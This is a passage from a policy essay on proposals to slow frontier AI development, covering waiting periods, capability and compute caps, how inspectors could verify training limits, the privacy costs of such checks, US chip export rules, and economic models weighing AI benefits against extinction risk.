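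How much this slows a company depends on how fast it is already moving. The table assumes that a company can't start on the next model until the wait ends.

| Time to build the next model | Speed left with a 14-day wait | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 60 days | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 15 days | 52% | 20% | 14% |

The wait slows a company only slightly while a model takes half a year to build, but would slow it a great deal if AI cut that to two weeks. However fast research became, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations of models a year, a 90-day wait four, and Anthropic's 14 days 26. The real slowdown would be smaller than in the table, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

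Amodei's waiting period doesn't limit how much better each model may be than the last. A company could go from a model that people can monitor to one they can't in a single generation, as long as it then waited. A perplexity limit is meant to prevent this, so the two plans could work together. Kaplan thinks his measures could be used with the waiting period. For instance, they could help decide which models are strong enough to trigger it.

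Amodei would also let the government block training or releases it considered too dangerous. This is the part of his plan that could work as a capability cap, since an official could keep refusing to let anyone train a stronger model. It is also the part most relevant to misuse, because a government could hold back a model until its biology safeguards passed a test, whereas the waiting period restricts a company's own research and would not hinder an attacker once the model is on sale. In June, the US government came close to blocking models without such a law, when its order on foreign nationals led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

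A government that dismisses the risks would never use the power, while one that wanted to punish a company could use it for reasons unrelated to safety. A published threshold would give companies some protection against such misuse, which is an argument for having a number like Pachocki's even if it is crude.

### Too weak, or too convenient

Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the industry would agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR described perplexity as a natural measure to track and base limits on. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing its scores despite some disadvantage to itself, and called on Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic published its scores four days later.

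Many people who want AI to slow down still think the limit is the wrong tool. Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on finished models lets companies keep discovering better methods. Those discoveries would accumulate unused, and if China stole them, the limit would probably collapse and progress would leap forward. He would restrict the research itself, preferably by limiting the compute companies may use for it. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that crossing a threshold is safe. If he is right, an honestly enforced limit would become a long halt, and companies would be under great pressure to accept weak evidence. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until there are agreed rules.

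Amodei gets similar criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but calls the safety standard Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". Amodei wants Anthropic to stay at or near the front so that its good practices put more pressure on competitors. Mowshowitz objects that this also makes everyone race towards superintelligence, and that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

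Others suspect the companies' motives. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The criticism has some merit, because a large company can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and the leader stays ahead if every company waits the same number of days.

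But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he says that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. A company looking mainly for protection would ask for the opposite on both points. OpenAI's plan also fits the accusation less well because a common limit stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. Whether OpenAI would lose by that depends on where the first limit is set, and a company that helps choose the measure and the limit has a chance to choose ones that suit it.

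The political debate is confused partly because people use "pacing" for very different policies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what it would involve, so opponents attack its supporters for things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits it wouldn't bring. He expects governments to try it anyway, after more incidents or alarm at the speed of progress, and fears they will adopt a bad plan if nobody has worked out a better one.

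*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), one of the more detailed plans, would cap the share of its compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable, rather than limit perplexity or the date on which the company may use a model. In the paper's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute this way and would have to move most of that to serving customers and to safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI research done by AI accelerates out of control, by about a year. They think this delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to prepare something more durable. Customers would lose less than under a ceiling on capability, since more chips would be available to run existing models, but the plan works only if an independent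 auditor can verify what the chips are doing.

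## What enforcing a training cap would require inspectors to watch

An auditor has to find out what a company's chips are doing to know whether it is keeping to Larsen and Dean's cap, and any limit on training needs similar checks. Supporters of such limits often say the checks would be much less intrusive than watching users. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that because so few companies make the hardware, a worldwide limit on computation wouldn't require the "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance" it may seem to. Only ASML makes the machines that etch AI chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and a few companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. Aguirre thinks inspectors could rely on automatic readings of how much computing takes place, without direct access to data or models.

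MIRI is more cautious about its own draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it concedes that the plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although it thinks the present course is riskier. The disagreement is partly about the rules, since MIRI's limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's and comes with a ban on some research.

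The draft relies on five kinds of check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), another MIRI publication, estimates how soon governments could use most of these methods. The last column of the table is based mainly on those estimates.

| Check | People it covers | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Chip designers, manufacturers and buyers | How many chips exist and who has them | Few companies to cover, but governments still have to build the system |
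| Locating existing chips | Anyone who may own a large cluster | Where the chips are and whether they move | Inspections could start immediately; remote checks need more secure chips |
| Telling training from inference | Data centre operators, possibly their users | Anything from the volume of data traffic to code and memory contents | Most methods need years of research |
| Inspecting sites | Data centre owners and staff | Equipment, wiring and some records | Could start immediately if governments allow entry |
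| Checking on researchers | AI scientists and engineers | Who is working on what | Interviews and whistleblowing have strong precedents |

### Finding the chips

Tracking new chips is the check that best fits Aguirre's description. TSMC knows how many AI chips it makes, and an inspectorate could trace each one to its buyer and record it in a register, as governments do with cars. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that computing is easy to measure, for example in operations per second or memory, so inspectors would have clear figures to check. It also points out that this kind of control is contested because some countries already restrict exports of the hardware. A government that has been refused chips may suspect that the register is a way to keep denying it access.

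Chips already sold are harder to find. MIRI would have intelligence agencies and police look for them using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, tips from insiders and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand entry to a suspicious site. These searches would also affect people who own no AI chips, such as companies that use unusually large amounts of electricity to mine cryptocurrency.

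Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately. A less intrusive method would have each chip report its own location. The chip would use a secret cryptographic key to sign replies to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Replies to several servers narrow the location.

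This could tell an inspector which country a chip is in without revealing much else about its owner. But anyone who extracted the key could fake a chip's location, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering first. Until chips have that protection, inspectors would have to visit them in person.

### Telling training from inference

Besides a register of chips, inspectors need evidence of how operators use them, because the same chips can run a model for users during the day and train a new one at night.

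Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data traffic especially promising. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its parameters, whereas chips that answer questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let the chips within a group communicate freely but give the group only a slow connection to the outside.

If a model has 100 billion parameters and each correction takes two bytes, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection that carries 125 megabytes a second takes about 27 minutes, so sending 100,000 sets during a training run would take five years. If the same chips produced 100,000 tokens of answers a second, at four bytes each, they would use only about a third of 1 per cent of the connection's capacity. Inspectors would have to check the equipment in person, but they wouldn't need to see any code or conversations.

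A group could still train a model by itself. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips. If these were H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed, they would take about seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's limit, and 62 years to perform 10²⁶. Slow connections between groups could therefore enforce a high limit with little intrusion, but enforcing MIRI's limit this way would require much smaller groups or inspectors with some knowledge of what each group was doing.

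Inspectors could use the data centre's own records to check for forbidden training runs. The operator would record every job, the inspectors would confirm as many as they could, and the operator would then show that the remaining chip time was too short for a forbidden run. When the limit is low, the records must be very complete. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, the operator would have to account for more than 99 per cent of that total.

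One way to confirm a record is to repeat some of the declared jobs and compare the results. Whoever does this would need the code and data, which may include trade secrets or, if the job was answering questions, users' conversations. They would also need a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Alternatively, a secure processor next to each chip could take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job without revealing the contents. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips.

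Most of the other methods they reviewed needed years of research, and the field has continued to develop. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes pilot projects and the kind of claim researchers hope to prove, such as that a set of chips is doing only inference. Some designers also take users' privacy seriously. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* puts privacy first in its list of the most important properties of a verification system.

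Scher and Thiergart argue that governments needn't wait for better technology, because greater access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for it. That makes an early agreement more feasible, but it would also make the first inspections the most intrusive. Under MIRI's draft, for example, inspectors would begin with continuous physical access to the chips and might later visit less often if tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips proved reliable.

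Governments might also insist on more than the least intrusive check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that countries' ability to reach an agreement may depend on how well they can verify each other's compliance. For example, a Chinese official who suspects an American company of cheating is unlikely to accept a meter reading from an American-designed chip.

### Inspectors inside the data centre

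Site inspections would most expose the owners and staff of data centres. An inspector who counts chips and checks cables learns nothing about users' conversations but may learn a good deal about how a company builds its systems. MIRI lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its plan. The risk is considerable when the inspectors come from a rival country and the site also runs models for that country's competitors or armed forces.

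The number of sites inspectors would have to visit depends on the limit and on how well scattered machines can work together. The largest training runs probably now take place in a few very large data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban would lead violators to spread the work over many smaller ones, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would cover many universities, hospitals and banks that have no interest in superintelligence.

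### Asking researchers what they are working on

Inspectors need different evidence to enforce a ban on research, because someone can think of a better training method without using any monitored chips. MIRI would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective. Both methods can reveal many kinds of violation, including secret chip production.

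Whistleblowers work best against large projects. If each person on a secret project had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent for a project of 100 people (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) and about 4 per cent for a project of two. Training a frontier model takes a large staff, but improving a training method may take only two people, so an inspectorate would have to watch each researcher much more closely to enforce the research ban as reliably as the training limit.

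MIRI estimates that this would affect thousands or tens of thousands of people, far fewer than the billion whose conversations AI companies already check. But it would intrude more on each person's life. ChatGPT's software checks what a user types into one product, while an interviewer could ask a scientist what she has been thinking about and who she has discussed it with. A colleague with a grudge could also report her for legal work.

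### An audited account of a company's computing

Larsen and Dean's scheme, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, would start by having each AI company log everything that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would name the employee responsible and include the code and datasets. For a customer's conversation with the company's AI, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens, the transcript and whether the conversation is used for training. Each entry would also give the type of chip, how many hours it ran and when.

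The company would then use AI and human reviewers to sort these jobs by whether they make AI more capable. Any that do count as capabilities work, even if they also make AI safer. Larsen and Dean admit they can't define this category precisely. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish its totals, its methods, an estimate of its errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capability. An independent auditor would verify all this. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel with penalties for false reports, such as financial disclosures.

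Their example shows how a company might use its chips before and after a cap.

| Share of computing, per cent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capability | 64 | 19 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The small remainder is for conversations that the company also uses to train its models, which would count towards the cap. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay assumes a stricter cap of 15 per cent. They published the plan quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

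The log would therefore include customers' conversations by default, along with something that identifies the account. The exception is for customers with zero data retention, which means the AI company doesn't keep what they write. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* that OpenAI is offering this to eligible customers who connect their own software to its models, mainly organisations that handle sensitive material such as health data or financial records. A hospital could keep its conversations out of the log this way, but a patient asking ChatGPT about an illness at home probably couldn't.

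An auditor could check the number of chip-hours without reading the transcripts in the log, and the public would see only totals and project descriptions. But somebody might do AI research through an ordinary customer account, and the auditor couldn't detect that from chip-hours alone. To catch it, the auditor would have to read some transcripts, run software that reads them, or trust the company's own classification.

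*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the same group, suggests limiting how much risk a company may create, and says auditors would have to be able to tell which interactions use AI to automate AI research. Another option in the paper would require a company to use, for example, 70 per cent of its computing for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results of that safety research. Outsiders could then check whether it was really capabilities work, so auditors would have fewer judgements to make. Auditors would still have extensive access inside the company, but mostly to check where the computing went.

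The accounts also have to be accurate enough for the rule they support. Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown if companies were under strong pressure to cheat, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21. A cap on a company's share of computing would keep much of its effect despite such an error, but MIRI's limit would be unenforceable. In a month, a company with a million H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations with 6 per cent of its computing, which is about sixty times the limit for one training run.

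Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors must check that the computing they can see matches the company's description, and that the company isn't using other computing they can't see. Outside estimates may help with the second check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates, first published in September, of how much computing OpenAI, Anthropic and three other developers use. If a company declared far less than the estimate, an auditor would have reason to ask why, and could notice the gap without reading anyone's conversations. The estimates have wide margins of error, though, so they are more likely to reveal an undeclared data centre than a single undeclared rack.

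Lifland thinks nearly every plan to slow AI needs these accounts. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, for example, auditors would have to know that none of a company's internal jobs were using the new model too early, and that its staff weren't getting the same help from a public product, whether its own or another company's. A rule about dates would therefore require many of the same inspections as a rule about computing.

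### What the American chip rule asks about customers

A US rule now requires some companies to find out who uses rented AI chips. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, wants to stop people from evading chip export restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the agency had held since 2009 that its export rules didn't cover cloud computing. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip abroad.

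Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule covers companies with headquarters in those countries and companies whose ultimate parent is based there, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across all data centres that are linked and work as one.

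This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 using 16-bit numbers scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. That is nearly fifty times the cluster size at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft.

To comply, a data centre operator has to know where its large customers are headquartered, who ultimately owns them, how much computing they use, and whether its own sites count as linked. An exporter needs some of this information too, so details about customers may pass up the supply chain. The rule's exception for commercial recommender systems presumably requires some knowledge of what the chips are for. The other tests concern the customer's identity and the amount of computing, so an operator can apply them without reading the output of a customer's model.

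The rule is the nearest existing example of the customer checks that a cap based on chips would need, and it supports Aguirre's view that these checks can concentrate on large companies. It does not cap capability, since an American company may use as many chips as it likes and a Chinese company may do so with a licence.

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* of 2024 shows how the same idea can reach individuals. It would have required American cloud providers to establish whether customers were foreign and verify the identity of those who were. According to the National Law Review, the information collected would have included names, addresses, telephone numbers, means and source of payment, and the internet address and time of each login. The rule defined a customer as any individual or organisation that contracts for an account. A provider can't tell who is foreign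 without asking everyone, so an American student renting a server for a course project would have had to answer questions too.

### Uranium and chips

Supporters of training limits often compare AI chips to enriched uranium, as Aguirre does. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure a country's nuclear material, compare the result with the operator's accounts, and leave cameras and tamper-evident seals behind. They do not monitor the people who use electricity from nuclear power stations. The agency pays particular attention to amounts that could make a bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

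A register of chips, with cameras at the data centres, would track hardware much as nuclear inspections track fuel, but it wouldn't show what the chips had been used for. Weapons-grade uranium is physically different from reactor fuel, and an inspector can detect traces of it on a cloth wiped across a surface. A chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it does after answering users' questions. Inspecting a chip's memory could also expose people's private messages, a problem that doesn't arise with fuel rods.

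Aguirre thinks chips should be easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build security into them. A chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working after a set number of operations until someone renews its licence. If these features worked reliably, they would replace many inspection visits, but they would also give whoever issued the licences far more power than a nuclear inspector, who can't disable uranium remotely.

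Nuclear inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China accept IAEA inspections voluntarily and exclude their weapons sites. A training cap would need inspectors at the most valuable AI facilities in both countries. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent, because it bound two rivals. American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived next to an American one in Utah, to check what came out of the gates. They could do this without learning how the missiles worked. Watching shipments from a chip factory would be similar, but watching what a data centre computes would be more like going inside the missile factory.

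The IAEA's powers have also grown. After the 1991 Gulf War, it became clear that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking its declared material. Governments then agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and requires countries to report some research that involves no nuclear material. An AI inspectorate that missed a secret training run would probably ask for similar powers.

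### How the inspections would spread

A training cap would need wider inspections as training came to require fewer chips. If the number needed fell threefold each year, the rate MIRI uses, about five chips could do after one year what an unmonitored cluster of 16 can do today, and about two could do it after two years. After three years, a single chip would be enough (16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6). To keep unmonitored owners as limited as they are today, inspectors would then have to register every chip that powerful.

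They could instead leave the threshold at 16 and accept that small clusters would become more capable. That would protect privacy but eventually allow people to train dangerous models undetected. Aguirre expects a fixed limit to apply to smaller clusters, and perhaps individual chips, as hardware improves. He concedes that his plan would raise privacy and surveillance objections in any case. His claim that only a few companies would be affected is reasonable for a high limit introduced now, but it becomes less reasonable every year unless something slows the improvement in training methods.

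The research ban is meant to slow the improvement of training methods. If it slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, it would take almost seven years, instead of three, for a single chip to match what 16 can do today. Interviewing researchers and limiting what they could publish would spare owners of small machines from inspections during those extra years. MIRI's draft describes its restrictions as narrow but notes that they may eventually expand. Some expansion seems likely, because people can find better training methods while working on something else.

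The ban also gives officials much more discretion than a limit on computing does. Two inspectors who count the chips in a building should get the same number, but they may disagree about whether a mathematician's paper materially advances superintelligence. A government that wanted to silence a critic could exploit that uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own plan to limit risk. They think it would be more vulnerable to malicious or incompetent officials than simple limits on computing, because assessing risk is so subjective.

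Governments could also abuse their control of the chips. Aguirre admits that, within one country, his system would look a lot like nationalising computation, though he considers that safer than having governments take over the most powerful AI itself. If chips needed regular licences to keep working, a government could refuse to renew the licences of an opposition newspaper or a foreign company it disliked. People who depended on AI for their work would find it hard to resist the government.

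MIRI replies that unrestricted AI also threatens freedom, because rulers could use it for mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression. That is a serious argument against the status quo. But while the draft treaty would stop rulers from getting stronger models, it would leave existing ones running. Those can already help police search recordings and messages, and the ban would give some rulers a new reason to use them on researchers suspected of breaking it.

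Aguirre suggests that a licence could require signatures from several independent parties, so that no party could switch off a chip or approve a forbidden run alone. This would help a company in a dispute with one government, but it would not protect a laboratory in a third country if the United States and China held the only signatures and both wanted its chips turned off.

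## What would be lost at a fixed capability level

Even a perfectly enforced cap would deprive people of whatever the forbidden models would have done for them. If governments had capped general AI models at the level of late 2025, when the strongest included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, people could have kept using those models and building products on them, but nobody could have trained a more capable one. What stronger models have done in the year since gives some idea of what would have been lost.

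### Results from the year after the freeze

The difference is clearest in mathematics. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and did worse on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

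In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. As Quanta Magazine explains, mathematicians wanted to know whether the solutions always stay well behaved. The model proved that they do not, because a tiny part of the fluid can begin to flow infinitely fast.

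On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. AI systems also produced new results in theoretical computer science and cryptography during the year.

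So far, people have learned less from the Riemann proof than its fame suggests. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians value a proof largely for methods they can use on other problems, and nobody has extracted those from this proof yet. They do now know that the hypothesis is true, so the many theorems they had proved by assuming it hold outright.

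A freeze might have delayed the Navier–Stokes result only briefly. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made by building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours followed about the origins of OpenAI's proof, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. If Buckmaster and Alpöge could have finished without AI newer than 2025, mathematics would have lost very little from the freeze.

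In computer security, a freeze would have left in place many of the 10,000 critical flaws that users of Mythos Preview reported, but it would also have denied attackers an equally good tool for finding them. The real harm would have come from unrepaired flaws that skilled people, or attackers with late-2025 models, could have found anyway. There may be many of these, because criminals and intelligence agencies found serious flaws long before AI could help them.

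The medical evidence is weaker. Anthropic reported a tenfold speed-up for parts of drug design, but it was assessing its own product, and a drug still has to go through laboratory work, trials and approval after it is designed. If design takes two years of a twelve-year project, a tenfold speed-up in design saves 1.8 years, or 15 per cent of the total.

### The cures that Amodei forecasts

Much larger medical benefits may come later. Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. That forecast depends on laboratories, trials and regulators as well as on models, and nothing from the past year comes close to confirming it.

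The forecast matters even to someone who doubts it. About 62 million people die each year. If the cures prevented half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 31 million preventable deaths. Someone who gave the forecast only a 1 per cent chance of being right would still have to count an expected loss of 310,000 lives for each year of delay. The same person should take a 1 per cent chance of an AI-assisted pandemic equally seriously. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, still thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would be worth having.

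### Lost, delayed or still within reach

His father's death is an example of a permanent loss. A cure that arrives ten years late still helps someone who falls ill in the eleventh year, but people who die in the meantime lose it for good. Damage from a cyberattack that an earlier repair would have prevented is also permanent. A theorem proved in 2046 is just as true, although the mathematicians who wanted to know the answer may have died by then. A permanent freeze would turn every delay into a permanent loss, except where people or narrower systems eventually got the same result.

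Many benefits don't require a stronger model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* observes that in many fields where mistakes are dangerous, organisations still use simple statistical methods, decades after researchers developed better ones. Part of the reason is caution. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A hospital that carefully tested a tool based on a late-2025 model might save lives that it would not save with a stronger model it had no time to test. There would still be years of such work to do after a freeze.

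Narrow scientific systems could provide other benefits. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Its developers have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of them shared a Nobel Prize for the work. They trained it for about 11 days on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips, each of which can perform 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40 per cent of full speed, the training took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, which is about a three-hundredth of the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The 16 H100s that the draft would leave unmonitored could complete the same training in less than a week.

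Predicting protein structures was unusually well suited to a narrow system like AlphaFold. Biologists had spent decades measuring about 170,000 structures that it could learn from, and a regular competition scored predictions against unpublished structures. No comparable collection exists for the causes of Alzheimer's disease, where part of the difficulty is deciding which question to ask. A general model can read the literature on a disease and suggest experiments, which AlphaFold can't do. Narrow systems can also be dangerous, as models of viral mutations show, so a government would have to judge them one at a time.

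Under a capability cap, a vaccine researcher could not use a stronger model to help work out why her virus grows poorly. If that help would have sped up her work, patients would wait longer for the vaccine.

### Jones on growth and the risk of extinction

Two formal models compare losses like these with the danger they might avert. Both are mainly about AI that destroys humanity, but their reasoning can also apply to misuse. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer if each year of use might end human life. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that each year of use raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as

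δ × v ≤ g

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6.

In Jones's main example, *g* is 10 per cent and *δ* is 1 per cent, figures he made up for illustration. Since 1 per cent × 6 is less than 10 per cent, people should start using the AI, and they should stop once *v* reaches 10. *v* rises as people get richer, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for *v* to go from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

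Small changes to these inputs can reverse the result. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, δ × v is 12 per cent, so people shouldn't use the AI at all. If the risk stays at 1 per cent but γ is 2, they should use it for only four and a half years and accept a total risk of about 4 per cent.

Jones's second model also allows for AI to lengthen lives. People face the whole extinction risk at once, when they adopt the AI. If they don't adopt it, they have 2 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly death rate. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking, in per cent.

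| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 | 57 | 93 | 95 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29 | 7.1 | 30 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 26.9 |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than 10 per cent growth does, because people soon have nearly all the benefit that consumption can give. Halving the death rate justifies much more risk, since a longer life and a lower risk of extinction both mean more years alive. Whether Amodei's cures are realistic therefore matters more to this calculation than any forecast of economic growth.

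The first rule also applies to misuse, because Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Suppose stronger models added a 1 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic that killed 15 per cent of the population. Each person's yearly risk of death would rise by 0.15 percentage points. Multiplied by 6, that is 0.9, so the models would have to raise consumption by at least 0.9 per cent for each year of use to be worth the danger. The pandemic's economic damage would raise that figure, and any lives saved by better medicine would lower it.

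Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse than the same number of expected deaths, which would justify more caution. His model also leaves out safety research, so waiting never makes the AI safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to cover pauses. An error in the code behind the results on pauses was corrected in August 2025, and the new results include some cases in which pausing is better than not pausing.

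### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom earlier used a thought experiment about bombs that are easy to make to argue for considering extreme precautions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he finds much less reason to delay AI. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom surgery is dangerous but waiting is eventually fatal. He deliberately counts only the interests of people alive now.

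His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is *x*, building it raises life expectancy when

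(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. This is a break-even point for average life expectancy, which is different from a risk that anyone should accept. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, as Bostrom himself points out. The result also depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

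Bostrom's later models allow people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In most of them the best delay is at most a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. The best delay is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and achieves little if it is very slow. The best delay is also longer for people who care less about the distant future, since centuries of extra life count for less to them, and when ordinary medicine is about to reduce deaths from ageing.

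The estimated loss from a delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, or 200 million deaths among eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, or under 0.8 per cent. The higher rate makes some sense over several decades, because today's population will age, but it overstates the loss in the first few years.

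Suppose the risk from superintelligence starts at 50 per cent and research reduces the remaining risk by a tenth each year. In a simple version of Bostrom's model with an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent, average life is longest if people wait about nine years, until the risk has fallen to 19 per cent. With an annual death rate of 0.75 per cent, the best wait is about 20 years, until the risk has fallen to 6 per cent.

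Leaving out future generations matters even more, because extinction would prevent all of them from living. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls it abhorrent to argue for accelerating AI in present circumstances, even though he is 58 and, by Bostrom's reasoning, older people have more to gain from speed than younger ones.

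Bostrom argues that poor and sick people would gain more than others from an early launch, and Jones expects people in the poorest countries to accept more risk for higher living standards. A freeze agreed mainly between rich governments would therefore place much of its burden on people who had little say in it.

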